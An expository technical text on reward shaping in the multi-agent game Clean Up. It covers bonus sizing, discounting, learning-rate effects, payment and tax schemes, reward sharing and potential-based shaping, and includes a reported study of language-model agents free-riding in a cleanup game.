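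Discounting makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Hughes and colleagues (2025) used, an apple on the last of 1000 steps is worth only about 0.00004 at the start of the episode, while a bonus on every step adds up to about $100b$. For that apple to outweigh the bonuses in the worst case, $b$ would have to be below 0.0000005. A bonus of 0.01 received now is worth as much as an apple about 458 steps away. This is partly why a bonus helps a novice, whose cleaning brings rewards late, but it also means an agent can prefer the bonus to a distant apple.

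Even where the rule holds, it preserves each agent's *own* order of preference, which is the source of the problem in a social dilemma. In the human study, a player gained about 93 apples by defecting among four cooperators. A bonus of 0.01 could offset at most 10 of those, even for a player who cleaned on every step. A bonus that meets the worst-case rule therefore leaves most of the incentive to defect in place.

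### Cancelling the bonus when the agent succeeds

ELLA, a 2021 method for agents that follow written instructions, allows a larger bonus by taking it back after a success. *EAGER* (2022) describes ELLA's two learned classifiers. A termination classifier recognises when the agent has finished a small task, and a relevance classifier judges whether that task helps with the larger instruction. The agent receives a bonus $\lambda$ for finishing a relevant task. If it then carries out the whole instruction, ELLA subtracts the bonuses from its reward, leaving only the main reward. The agent keeps its bonuses if the episode fails.

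The weight $\lambda$ now has to pass an easier test. Failed episodes earn at most $\lambda K$, so they stay below every success if

$$\lambda K < R_{\min},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the main reward of the least valuable success. For example, suppose that an episode allows ten bonuses and that two successes are worth 0.90 and 0.89, because one took slightly longer. An ordinary bonus would have to be below 0.001 to be certain of preserving their order. With the subtraction, their order is safe at any $\lambda$, and a value just under 0.089 still keeps every failure below both. The bonus is free to rank the failures, where a novice most needs guidance.

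With discounting, the deduction must be larger than the original bonus because it comes later. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a 0.01 bonus from 300 steps earlier requires a deduction of about 0.20.

This arrangement fits Clean Up poorly because the game has no point at which an agent has finished the task. A designer could count an episode as a success for an agent once it has eaten an apple. The bonus would then guide agents through the stage when there are no apples, and disappear from an agent's total once it ate one. An agent that cleaned throughout the episode and ate one apple would lose its cleaning bonus, while a free-rider would have no bonus to lose. The method could help with the learning obstacle, but it would leave the incentive obstacle unchanged.

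Adding a second bonus can also undermine the choice of weight for the first. *EAGER* chooses $\lambda$ with a method that relies on the main reward being sparse. In one experiment that added RIDE, an exploration reward, the method no longer worked because the agent had another regular source of reward. For the combination of ELLA and RIDE, *EAGER* reused the weight from ELLA's original experiments, noting that ELLA's and EAGER's weights were of the same order of magnitude.

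Under the counting rule, two bonuses must satisfy $b_1K_1 + b_2K_2 < \Delta$, so a larger total for one leaves less room for the other. In Clean Up, even a single bonus is hard to size, because the main reward is sparse at the beginning but frequent once the group has learned to keep apples growing. A weight that suited the empty orchard may therefore be wrong later in training.

### Five agents sharing a river

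The counting rule gives a bonus size that is certainly harmless, but not the size at which agents start to change their behavior. That threshold depends on how many others are cleaning, as an invented example with five agents shows.

Each agent is either a harvester, which harvests full time, or a cleaner, which splits its time between the orchard and the river. A cleaner eats half as many apples as a harvester and removes 0.2 units of pollution per step. With no cleaners, there are no apples. The table gives the apples eaten per step with one to five cleaners, and the bonus per unit of pollution removed at which the last of them would be willing to clean.

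| Cleaners | All five agents | Each harvester | Each cleaner | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | none |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.90 | – | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The shares follow from the totals. For example, with two cleaners and three harvesters, the cleaners together eat as much as one harvester. Dividing the total of 0.72 by four gives each harvester 0.18, and each cleaner gets half of that, 0.09.

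To find the bonus that brings in the $k$-th cleaner, compare its income after joining with what it would earn by continuing to harvest while $k-1$ others clean. Write $c_k$ for a cleaner's apples with $k$ cleaners and $h_{k-1}$ for a harvester's apples with one fewer. The agent gains nothing by staying in the orchard if

$$c_k + 0.2b \ge h_{k-1}.$$

The first cleaner needs no bonus, because it gets 0.05 apples per step by cleaning and would otherwise get none. If a second agent joined, its apples would fall from 0.10 to 0.09 per step. It cleans 0.2 units per step, so it needs a bonus of 0.05 per unit to make up the loss of 0.01. A third cleaner would lose 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06 and need a bonus of 0.30. A fourth would lose 0.09 and need 0.45, and a fifth would lose 0.12 and need 0.60.

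Without a bonus, the group settles with one cleaner and four free-riders, and eats half as many apples as it could. A bonus of 0.01 changes nothing, even if all five agents are expert cleaners, because it adds only 0.002 per step to a cleaner's income. At 0.05, a second agent has no reason not to clean, and the group's total can rise to 0.72 apples per step. Raising the bonus from 0.30 to 0.45 brings in a fourth cleaner but adds only 0.06 apples per step for the whole group. At 0.60, the fifth agent cleans too, but the group gets no more apples.

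Agents might also clean full time. A full-time cleaner removes 0.4 units per step and eats nothing, while a harvester can pick at most 0.36 apples per step. At a bonus of 0.90 per unit, the cleaner earns 0.36 per step. With any larger bonus, an agent earns more by cleaning than by harvesting, whatever the other agents do. All five would then stay at the river, and apples eaten would drop from 0.90 per step to zero. The total reward would still look good, because each agent would collect more than 0.36 per step in bonuses.

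This collapse can happen only if there is always enough waste to clean. Five full-time cleaners would remove 2 units per step, and even five half-time cleaners would remove 1, but in the 2018 game only about 0.5 units appear per step.

Suppose the inflow in the example is also 0.5, and the cleaners share it in proportion to their effort. Two cleaners can still remove 0.2 units each, but three get about 0.17 each, four get 0.125 and five get 0.1. The bonus needed rises to 0.36 for the third cleaner, 0.72 for the fourth and 1.20 for the fifth. With a bonus of 1, four agents would now split their time, one would harvest, and the group would eat the maximum of 0.90. None of them would gain by cleaning full time, because there wouldn't be enough waste to make it worthwhile.

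This may help explain why groups in *Should I tear down this wall?* still ate plenty of apples with a bonus of +1 per unit. The paper's antisocial players are another possible reason, since their penalty gave them an incentive to stay in the orchard.

### Income per step

In each comparison, the bonus mattered through the income it produced. If an agent removes $\rho$ units of pollution per step and gives up $\ell$ apples per step to do so, the bonus makes up for its loss when

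$$b\rho \ge \ell.$$

The bonus per unit is hard to judge without $\rho$. If each shot of the beam in the example removed three times as much waste, and there was enough waste to remove, a bonus of 0.10 would have the same effect as 0.30 has now. Grupen's cooking reward of 1 per tomato is much larger than his 0.01 for cleaning, but a pot takes only three tomatoes before somebody has to serve the soup, which limits how fast the cooks can earn the reward.

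The reward an agent gets from the bonus also changes as it learns. A novice that removes one unit of waste every 100 steps earns $0.01b$ per step. Once it can remove 0.2 units per step, it earns $0.2b$, twenty times as much. A designer who checks the bonus early in training could wrongly conclude that it is too weak to distort behavior, because the agents haven't yet learned to collect it often.

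How much an agent can earn from the bonus also depends on how many others are cleaning. If 0.5 units of waste arrive per step and the bonus is 1 per unit, a single agent that cleans up all the new waste would earn 0.5 per step, well above the 0.31 per step that an average player scored in *Should I tear down this wall?*. Four agents sharing the same waste would average 0.125 each. The bonus is therefore most attractive when hardly anyone is cleaning, which is when the group most needs another cleaner.

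In the human study, each extra step of cleaning was associated with about one fewer apple for the player, so a bonus would have to be about 1 per step of cleaning to offset the loss. If each step cleans one unit of waste, Grupen's bonus would offset about 1% of the loss, while the prosocial policy's +1 would offset all of it. This is only an association, and the human game had different rules, so the loss for a trained agent could be quite different. But an error of a few tens of percent would hardly matter, because one bonus is a hundred times as large as the other.

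A bonus can teach agents to clean even when it is far too small to change the incentives. An untrained agent faces a saturated river and has no apples to give up, so $\ell$ is zero and any positive bonus makes cleaning the better choice. Every agent can learn to walk to the river, aim and fire. Once apples appear, most of the group can do better by returning to the orchard, and the small bonus is not enough to keep them cleaning. Agent 1 in Grupen's experiment did this, living off another agent's cleaning even though its own cleaning would have earned the bonus.

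If the designer wants more agents to keep cleaning, the bonus has to be large enough for the next cleaner to break even, and it has to stay that large. Hughes and colleagues' reputation reward is a large term of this sort, because an agent that falls far behind can lose more reward per step than several apples provide. A designer can also let an algorithm learn the bonus instead of setting it by hand.

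### The smallest bonus that still teaches

The calculations so far favour a small bonus for teaching. In practice, the bonus can't be too small, because random variation in the agent's other rewards can mask its effect.

*Should I tear down this wall?* gives an idea of how large that variation is. It trained networks to predict each player's remaining score from the full state of the game. In Clean Up, the best network had a mean squared error of 748, or a typical error of about 27 apples. Some of this error is the network's own inaccuracy, but much of it comes from chance in the game and in the players' choices.

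Suppose an agent removes 100 more units of waste per episode than it used to. At $b = 0.01$, this earns it one extra unit of reward. Detecting that difference by averaging whole episodes requires estimating the agent's average score to within about half an apple. With random variation of 27 apples per episode, that takes around 3000 episodes, or 3 million steps. At $b = 0.0005$, safely within the worst-case rule, the extra reward is only 0.05, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 million episodes. Grupen's 25 million training steps amount to only 25,000 episodes of 1000 steps. At $b = 1$, the extra 100 units of reward would be detectable within a single episode.

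Learning algorithms need fewer episodes than these counts suggest, because the bonus arrives as soon as the agent removes the waste and the value estimate $V(s)$ absorbs some of the variation in what follows. Still, a bonus ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many episodes. At the very start of training, the orchard is empty, so there are no apples to cause the variation and the problem disappears.

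PPO also works against small bonuses in another way. It is usually trained with an entropy cost, a weight that rewards the policy for keeping its choices random so that it goes on exploring. Take an agent choosing between two actions, one of which is worth $A$ more than the other. With entropy cost $\eta$, the best trade-off is to favour the better action by odds of

$$e^{A/\eta} : 1.$$

Grupen tried entropy costs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. If two actions differ only by a bonus of 0.01, the odds of the agent choosing the one with the bonus are about 22,000 to 1 at the lowest entropy cost, 2.7 to 1 at the middle one and 1.2 to 1 at the highest. With a bonus of 0.001, the odds at the highest entropy cost are 1.02 to 1, so the agent would choose almost as if there were no bonus. The calculation ignores the apples that cleaning eventually produces, which is reasonable for an agent that hasn't yet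 seen any.

These odds also assume that the algorithm uses rewards at their original size. Many implementations rescale them, often by dividing by their recent standard deviation. If a novice earns a bonus $b$ on a fraction $p$ of steps and gets no other reward, the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The rescaled bonus is then

$$\frac{b}{b\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

and $b$ has cancelled out. If the novice earns the bonus once every 100 steps, its rescaled size is about 10, whether the designer chose 0.01 or 0.00001. Under this kind of rescaling, even a minute bonus can teach the first steps of cleaning.

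The effect weakens when other rewards appear. For an agent that eats an apple on 31% of steps, the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the rescaled value of a 0.01 bonus shrinks from 10 to about 0.02. Fines shrink it further. If an agent loses 50 to a fining beam once every 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 5, and the rescaled bonus is only 0.002. Untrained agents in Clean Up fire that beam constantly, so they might get almost nothing from the cleaning bonus until the fining becomes less frequent.

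Dividing every reward by the same number affects how quickly agents learn, but it doesn't change the ratio of the bonus to the reward for an apple. The bonus needed for another agent to prefer cleaning to harvesting therefore stays the same relative to the apple reward. Clipping, which lowers any reward above a fixed maximum to that maximum, can change the ratio. With a maximum of 1, Grupen's reward of 20 for delivering a soup would be no larger than the reward for putting a single tomato in the pot.

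## When agents can clean but still free-ride

Once every agent has learned to clean, a teaching bonus is no longer needed, but the river can still fill with waste if they free-ride. The designer then has to change who gains from cleaning, ideally after checking that the agents can in fact clean.

### Language-model agents that leave the river to others

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested language models in OpenCleanup, a version of Clean Up with hidden rules. Five copies of one model play together. At every step, each copy reads a text description of what it can see and replies with one action. Each copy is told that only the apples it eats count towards its score, and that cleaning the river helps everyone.

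An agent cleans by picking up two tools in a row and firing. Only 7 of the 16 possible ordered pairs do anything, and agents learn which by trying them on the waste. An agent has to lighten dark waste twice before clearing it, and each stage needs a different pair.

An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps, all on the same map with the same rules, and every trial starts with a fully polluted river. The models' weights never change. Between trials, each agent keeps a record of what its tools did, summaries of earlier trials and a short list of lessons it wrote. The researchers ran eight models with three seeds each, and each seed fixes one map and one set of rules.

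| Model | Step of first cleared cell, trial 1 → later trials | Cells cleared or lightened in first 50 steps, trial 1 → later trials | Total cleaning after trial 2 | Apples eaten after trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 → 16 | 7 → 37 | slightly less | steady or more |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59 → 17 | 6 → 21 | steady | steady or more |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70 → 17 | 1 → 21 | slightly less | fewer |
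| GPT-6-Sol | 58 → 11 | 6 → 18 | less | fewer |
| GPT-6-Luna | 67 → 14 | 3 → 16 | less | fewer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68 → 24 | 4 → 15 | less | fewer |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60 → 40 | 6 → 10 | less | fewer |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 324 → 63 | 0 → 8 | more | – |

GPT-6-Sol's teams took 58 steps to clear their first cell in trial 1 and an average of 11 in later trials, so they knew how to clean. Yet they cleaned less and ate fewer apples in trial 5 than in trial 2. Practice should help a team that lacks skill, so if a team has learned to start quickly but then cleans and earns less, the problem is more likely to be incentive. Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, was very slow at first and cleaned more as it learned the tools.

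The researchers also measured how widely each team shared the work. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cells the team cleared, the effective number of cleaners is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Five equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% of the clearing and the others do 10% each, the result is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B. The fall could be harmless specialisation, so total cleaning matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept up both their total cleaning and their apples, so their teams seem to have divided the labour sensibly.

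The measure counts only cells that an agent finishes clearing, so an agent that spends the trial lightening dark waste for others to finish counts as doing nothing. Some of the apparent concentration may therefore be teamwork.

The agents' notes make the free-riding easier to see. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6-Luna agent wrote, "I ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river." A teammate in the same trial had cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps at the river and eaten nothing.

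However, individual free-riders may also lack some of the skill. By its third trial, one GPT-6-Sol agent had tried eight pairs of tools, only one of which had any effect, and it had never cleared a cell. Its notes advised leaving the cleaning to three teammates while it harvested, which meant it would never learn the remaining tools.

To confirm that the game is a social dilemma, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew its Schelling diagram with GPT-6-Luna, telling some agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. The diagram showed greed but no fear, as in the human study.

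### The mixed team

The researchers then put five different models on one team: every model in the table except GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after it noticed that a teammate never did, and its share of the clearing grew over the trials. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude ate far fewer than it did alongside copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

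Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the river but loses out by doing so. Claude clearly lost out, but it probably had some help. In one episode, it noted that three teammates were lightening waste for it to finish, and the count of cleared cells doesn't include their work.

The outcome was different in OpenHarvest, a companion game in which an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Claude's agent soon stopped holding back from eating apples because its teammates ate whatever it left. Free-riders benefit from a cleaner's work without undoing it, but they can easily undo one agent's restraint.

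A designer can't count on having an agent like this, especially when training rewards each agent for the apples it collects, because that favors agents that leave the river. The remedies below therefore change how much an agent gains from cleaning or loses by harvesting.

### Agents that pay each other

In the method of Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, known as LIO, each agent has a second neural network that decides how much reward to give the other agents. The network sees what the others have just done and gives each of them a payment, between 0 and 2 per step in Clean Up. An apple is worth 1. Agent $j$ then learns from its apples plus all the payments it receives:

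$$r_j = r_j^{\text{apples}} + \sum_{i \ne j} \text{payment}_{i \to j}.$$

The hard part is learning whom to pay. A payment made today changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for benefits within the same episode, so it gets little evidence that paying helps. LIO deals with the delay in four steps:

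1. The agents play an episode and make payments.
2. Every agent updates its policy, using its apples and the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer changes its payment network in the direction that would have earned it more apples in the second episode.

For the last step, the payer needs to know how a slightly larger payment would have affected its own apples. If $\eta_i$ stands for the settings of its payment network, $\hat\theta_j$ for agent $j$'s policy after the update, and $J_i$ for the payer's expected apples, the chain rule gives

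$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

Differentiating through another agent's learning update involves two factors. The first is how the payment changes what agent $j$ learns, and the second is how that change affects the payer.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large a payment has to be. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the payment for cooperating has to exceed any payment for defecting by more than 1. With a smaller difference, the recipient still learns to defect. The payer gains 2 when the other player cooperates, so it still comes out almost 1 ahead after a payment slightly above 1.

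Two agents learned to play Clean Up on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, with 50-step episodes and five runs. One agent became the cleaner, and the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The pair collected many more apples than agents without payments, and came close to the score of a central controller trained on their joint reward. The agents without payments also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples, so they lacked incentive more than skill.

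Agents incur almost no penalty for making payments, which are not deducted from their apples. The payment network's penalty is 0.0001 times the amount it gives away, so paying the maximum for all 50 steps would give away 100 units of reward for a penalty of 0.01. The researchers found this weight hard to set. If it is too high, the network stops paying before any agent has learned from the payments, and if it is zero, the network may pay for no reason. Their proof that two LIO agents end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma assumes no penalty for payments and lets the payment for cooperation keep rising.

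The behavior that the network rewards can also change during training. At several points up to 35,000 episodes, it gave a much larger reward to a scripted agent that hit the waste than to one that fired and missed. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses as well, so the reward had become partly an action bonus. This probably happened because its real partner no longer missed, which left the network without new examples of misses to compare with hits.

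Each payer also needs to know how the others learn. In the simplest version, it has direct access to their policies and updates. In a decentralised version, tested in another game, it needs access to the other agents' observations, actions and rewards to estimate their policies.

LIO has not held up well when others have changed the setting. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) ran it with two agents and again got a cleaner and a harvester. They report that with three agents "no clear strategy evolves".

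### A tax on harm to the group

A Pigovian tax, such as a carbon tax, charges people for harm they cause to others. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao et al., 2023) applies the idea to learning agents. A central program, the tax planner, lowers the rewards of agents that make the group worse off and raises the rewards of those that make it better off.

The charge starts from the total reward $W$ that all the agents can expect. Let $a^*$ be the best joint action and $a_i$ what agent $i$ actually does. The harm it causes is

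$$E_i = W(a^*) - W(a^*_{-i}, a_i),$$

where the second term assumes that everyone else still acts as well as possible. The agent should then learn from $r_i - E_i$. (The main text of the paper prints a plus sign, which would reward agents for causing harm. The proof in its appendix needs a minus.)

Even with the minus sign, the charge is smaller than a standard Pigovian tax, because $W$ includes the agent's own gain. Suppose an agent leaves the river and eats 10 more apples while the others lose 15. The total falls by 5, so after a charge of 5 the agent is still 5 apples ahead. A standard Pigovian tax would charge it 15. The smaller charge deters the agent only if the others lose more than twice what it gains. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the other player loses exactly twice what the defector gains, so the charged player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

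The planner never calculates $E_i$ directly, so the gap may matter less in practice. At each step it sees the whole map and every agent's action and reward, and it chooses a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance share $\delta_i$ for each agent. The amount added to agent $i$'s reward is

$$F_i = -\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

For example, if four harvesters each eat an apple at a tax rate of 0.25 and the cleaner receives the whole pool, each harvester keeps 0.75 and the cleaner gets 1. The planner can also save tax in a bank, so a cleaner can be paid when nobody is eating. The planner learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the agents' total reward, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

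Hua and colleagues prove that suitable rates exist when the other agents' behaviour is treated as part of the environment. But the required rate is $E_i$ divided by the agent's reward, which can easily exceed 100%. A tax limited to what an agent has just eaten can't match a larger harm, and it takes nothing from an agent that is waiting in the orchard with nothing to eat.

In Clean Up with two agents, the method came close to the best possible total on both of LIO's maps. The result on the smaller map is weak evidence about free-riding, because ordinary selfish agents did nearly as well there. Yang and colleagues had stopped agents from turning so they could not stand among the apples and fire at the river. Hua and colleagues let them turn again, which may have allowed a selfish agent to clean without giving up many apples. LIO failed to learn efficient policies in these runs. When the agents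 could not turn, the tax still worked on the larger map, while LIO was unstable.

The test with five agents is more informative. It used an 18-by-25-cell map, 1000-step episodes and a much lower rate of apple growth. The taxed agents collected more apples than agents trained with PPO or with two methods that add other intrinsic rewards. In an example episode, one agent cleaned full time, two only harvested and two did both. The harvesters paid heavy taxes and the full-time cleaner received large allowances.

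None of those methods had a planner that could see everything, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tax formula. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs. The planner has to process every agent's information, and the researchers suggest a decentralised version as future work to reduce that computation.

### A penalty for being ahead

The inequity-aversion penalty of Hughes and colleagues (2018) needs no planner and no payments. An agent loses reward when it has recently eaten more apples than the others:

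$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_i - e_j,\, 0).$$

Here $e_i$ is a fading count of the agent's recent reward, updated by

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

The full formula also has a penalty for earning *less* than others, which Yang and colleagues set to zero in their tests. They used $\beta = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Both penalties compare how much agents eat, unlike the reputation term in the 2025 study, which compares how much they clean.

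Even with a weight of 0.05, the penalty can remove most of an apple's value, because each apple stays in the agent's count for many steps. The count shrinks by about 6% per step, so a single apple adds about 16.8 to it, summed over time. If the agent is ahead of everyone throughout, the penalties for that apple total 0.05 × 16.8 = 0.84, which reduces its value from 1 to 0.16. In a group of five where four agents eat equally and one cleaner eats nothing, each harvester is ahead of just one other agent, and the penalty per apple is 0.21.

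The penalty makes eating less attractive to an agent that is already ahead. Cleaning becomes a better use of its time, partly because it helps the others catch up, but the agent could also avoid the penalty by standing still. If nobody in the group has learned to clean, everybody has zero apples, so the penalty is zero and the agents have no extra reason to go to the river. The method therefore suits agents that can already clean.

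Hughes and colleagues reported that inequity aversion improved cooperation in Clean Up, but two later comparisons were less favourable. Yang and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents found apples but competed for them, and scored well below LIO. Hua and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents did nearly as well as possible on the 7 by 7 map but badly on the 10 by 10 map. Both groups tested inequity aversion as a baseline for their own methods, and used two agents where the original game had five.

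The formula suggests why inequity aversion might work badly with two agents. LIO's pair did best when one cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. Under inequity aversion, the penalty would cancel 84% of that harvester's reward for each apple, even though this arrangement produces the most apples. The agents could avoid the loss by taking turns, but walking between the river and the orchard takes time. Inequity aversion also requires each agent to observe how much all the others have earned.

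### How much reward agents have to share

Sharing apples directly is simpler than taxing or rewarding particular actions. Researchers can also ask precisely what the smallest amount of sharing is that removes the temptation to defect.

Suppose that defecting gains an agent $g$ and costs the others $h$ in total. If each agent values a reward to someone else at $s$ times a reward to itself, cooperating is better when

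$$s\,h > g, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{g}{h}.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so $s$ must be above one half. With two players, each can then keep at most two thirds of its reward and must give the rest to the other. Richard Willis and co-authors define a game's self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep. A level near 100% means that agents need to share very little.

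Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use a closely related measure, the altruism level. They give each agent the objective

$$u_i = (1-\alpha)\,p_i + \alpha \sum_j p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is its own payoff, and look for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium. Another player's payoff counts for $\alpha$ and the agent's own for 1, so $\alpha$ plays the same part as $s$. In the prisoner's dilemma it also comes out at one half.

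In the SocialJax experiments on Clean Up, seven agents collected nothing at a sharing ratio of 0 and did well at 0.25, the next value tested. The smallest ratio that works in training is somewhere between the two. At 0.25, each agent kept 40% of its reward and gave 10% to each of the other six. Skilled agents might need less sharing, since in training it also had to help novices discover cleaning. The minimum would also differ between maps, and between a group with one cleaner and one with four, as the rising bonuses in the earlier five-agent example suggest.

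Agents may not choose to share rewards even if sharing would help them. Kölle and colleagues let two players in the prisoner's dilemma decide at each step whether to pool their rewards, which happened only if both agreed. The players learned to refuse and to defect. In another version, players could gradually trade shares of each other's future rewards, 10% at a time. They learned to cooperate, each holding about 40% of their own reward and 60% of the other player's, nearly twice the share calculated to be necessary.

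In Clean Up, the same researchers had two agents choose at the start of each episode how much of their own reward to keep, and applied the higher of the two choices to both. One agent then learned to clean and the other to harvest. Their joint score reached about 11, but it was unclear whether it would stay there. Imposing an equal split also led one agent to clean, and learning was steadier than under LIO. This suggests that a designer who controls the rewards may do better to set the shares than to let the agents choose them.

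### Changing the objective on purpose

All these remedies involve a trade-off. A payment too small to outweigh the gain from free-riding leaves skilled agents in the orchard, but with one large enough to change the equilibrium, the agents are no longer learning to maximise their own apples. LIO's cleaner eats very little and gets much of its reward from payments, so it learns to do whatever earns them. If the payments later stop, an agent that keeps learning again has an incentive to leave the river.

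But a designer may want to change the objective. If the aim was always for the group to eat as many apples as possible, rewarding each agent for its own apples was a mistake, and sharing the reward corrects it. If every agent receives the group's total reward, any set of policies that maximises that total is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total further by changing its own policy.

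A poor outcome can also be an equilibrium. In SocialJax, where apples don't grow until three agents cooperate, an agent that starts cleaning alone doesn't raise the total reward, even if everyone shares that reward. Giving agents the group's objective removes their conflict of interest, but they still have to find a good set of policies together.

How far the reply applies depends on how the agents are rewarded. If LOPT's taxes and allowances balance, the agents' total reward is still the number of apples they eat. LIO creates new reward whenever one agent rewards another, so a rising total doesn't necessarily mean more apples. Inequity aversion makes agents value equality, and they may give up apples to get it. The reply applies least to a large cleaning bonus, which can make agents prefer cleaning the river when the group needs someone to harvest.

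Xu and colleagues propose measuring group welfare as the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, and maximising that instead of the total return. They warn that maximising the total can demand an extreme sacrifice from one individual, such as a healthy person donating a kidney to a stranger. In Clean Up, the highest total might come from one agent cleaning for the whole game and eating nothing. The logarithm falls without limit as a return approaches zero, so their objective rules out leaving any agent with no apples.

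The fairer objective can also require less altruism. With payoffs of $T$ for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $S$ for cooperating alone, the altruism level becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

The payoffs have to be positive, so we add 4 to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives $T = 4$, $R = 3$ and $S = 1$. The required level is then about 0.26, compared with 0.5 when agents maximise the plain total. Adding 10 instead raises it to about 0.42, although the two games differ only in the constant added. A designer using this objective therefore has to choose the zero point of the payoffs before calculating how much agents should care about one another.

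## Writing the bonus so that the best policies stay the same

Taxes and payments between agents are meant to change what the agents learn to maximise. But a designer who only wants novices to learn to clean needs a bonus that speeds up learning without changing the objective. The worst-case rule does this by keeping the bonus tiny. Potential-based shaping allows a bonus of any size but restricts its form. The designer gives every state of the game a score, called its potential, and bases the agent's bonus on changes in that score.

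### Paying for changes in the river

If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, the bonus for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent learns from its main reward plus $F$.

For the river, let the potential be −0.01 times the number of units of pollution, and ignore discounting for now ($\gamma = 1$). An agent that removes three units raises the potential by 0.03 and receives a bonus of 0.03. If three new units then appear, it loses 0.03. Letting pollution build up and clearing it again therefore earns no net bonus.

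A flat bonus of 0.01 per unit of waste removed gives an agent 0.03 for each round in which it removes three units. About 500 new units appear per episode, enough for 166 rounds, and the total bonus equals the reward for five apples. The flat bonus also rewards an agent that holds the river at 31% pollution by removing each new unit. Under the potential-based bonus, that agent loses 0.01 when each new unit appears, and removing the unit only makes up the loss.

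Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this form. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack it. (The best-known failure is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.)

### Why the payments cancel

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

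Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of $N$ steps with unshaped return $U$, the shaped return is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is set before it acts. If the game never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

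Ng and colleagues' theorem states that a policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Their proof works one action at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that $Q(s,a)$ equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped game, so

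$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted amount is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen (2016) adds in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, that the identity holds for any policy, not only the optimal one. A nearly optimal policy in the shaped game is therefore nearly optimal in the original.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one game. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build such a game from three states. An agent can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second. If the bonuses on the detour add up to $D$ more than the bonus on the direct route, the game gives the direct route a main reward of $D/2$. The direct route is then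 better without bonuses, but the detour is better by $D/2$ with them. A potential-based bonus avoids this because $D$ is always zero.

Under the necessity result, a flat bonus may still be harmless in Clean Up, but a designer who uses one has to rely on facts about the game, such as the size of an apple's reward or the rate at which waste appears.

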